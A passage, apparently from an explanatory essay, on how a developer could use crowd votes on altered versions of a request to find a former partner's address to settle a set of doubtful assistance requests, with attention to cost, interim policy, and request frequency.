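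The remaining rule is to return doubtful requests to the judges, starting with the two altered versions of the former partner's request described earlier. If the crowd refuses the version without conflict, that settles all eight doubtful requests that lack consent but involve no conflict, because each is at least as strong a case for refusing as that version. Refusing the version in which the former partner consents settles the other eight. A vote to help with either version settles only that version, because the other seven requests in its group are stronger cases for refusing. The developer may then need six more votes for that group, so settling all sixteen requests takes between two and fourteen votes.

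Asking the voters again replaces guesses with new verdicts, but it takes time and money, and the voters may be inconsistent or have changed their minds. The developer also needs a temporary policy, because someone who needs an address today can't wait for another vote. Refusing every doubtful request in the meantime means treating the vote as settling 24 requests, while helping with them means treating it as settling 8.

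The developer can reduce the work by asking first about the requests that users send most often. With the invented frequencies used earlier, about 79% of all requests lack consent but involve no conflict or court order. In about 1%, the former partner consents despite a history of conflict. A vote on the version without conflict is therefore well worth holding, while the most demanding reason may be good enough for the rare requests.
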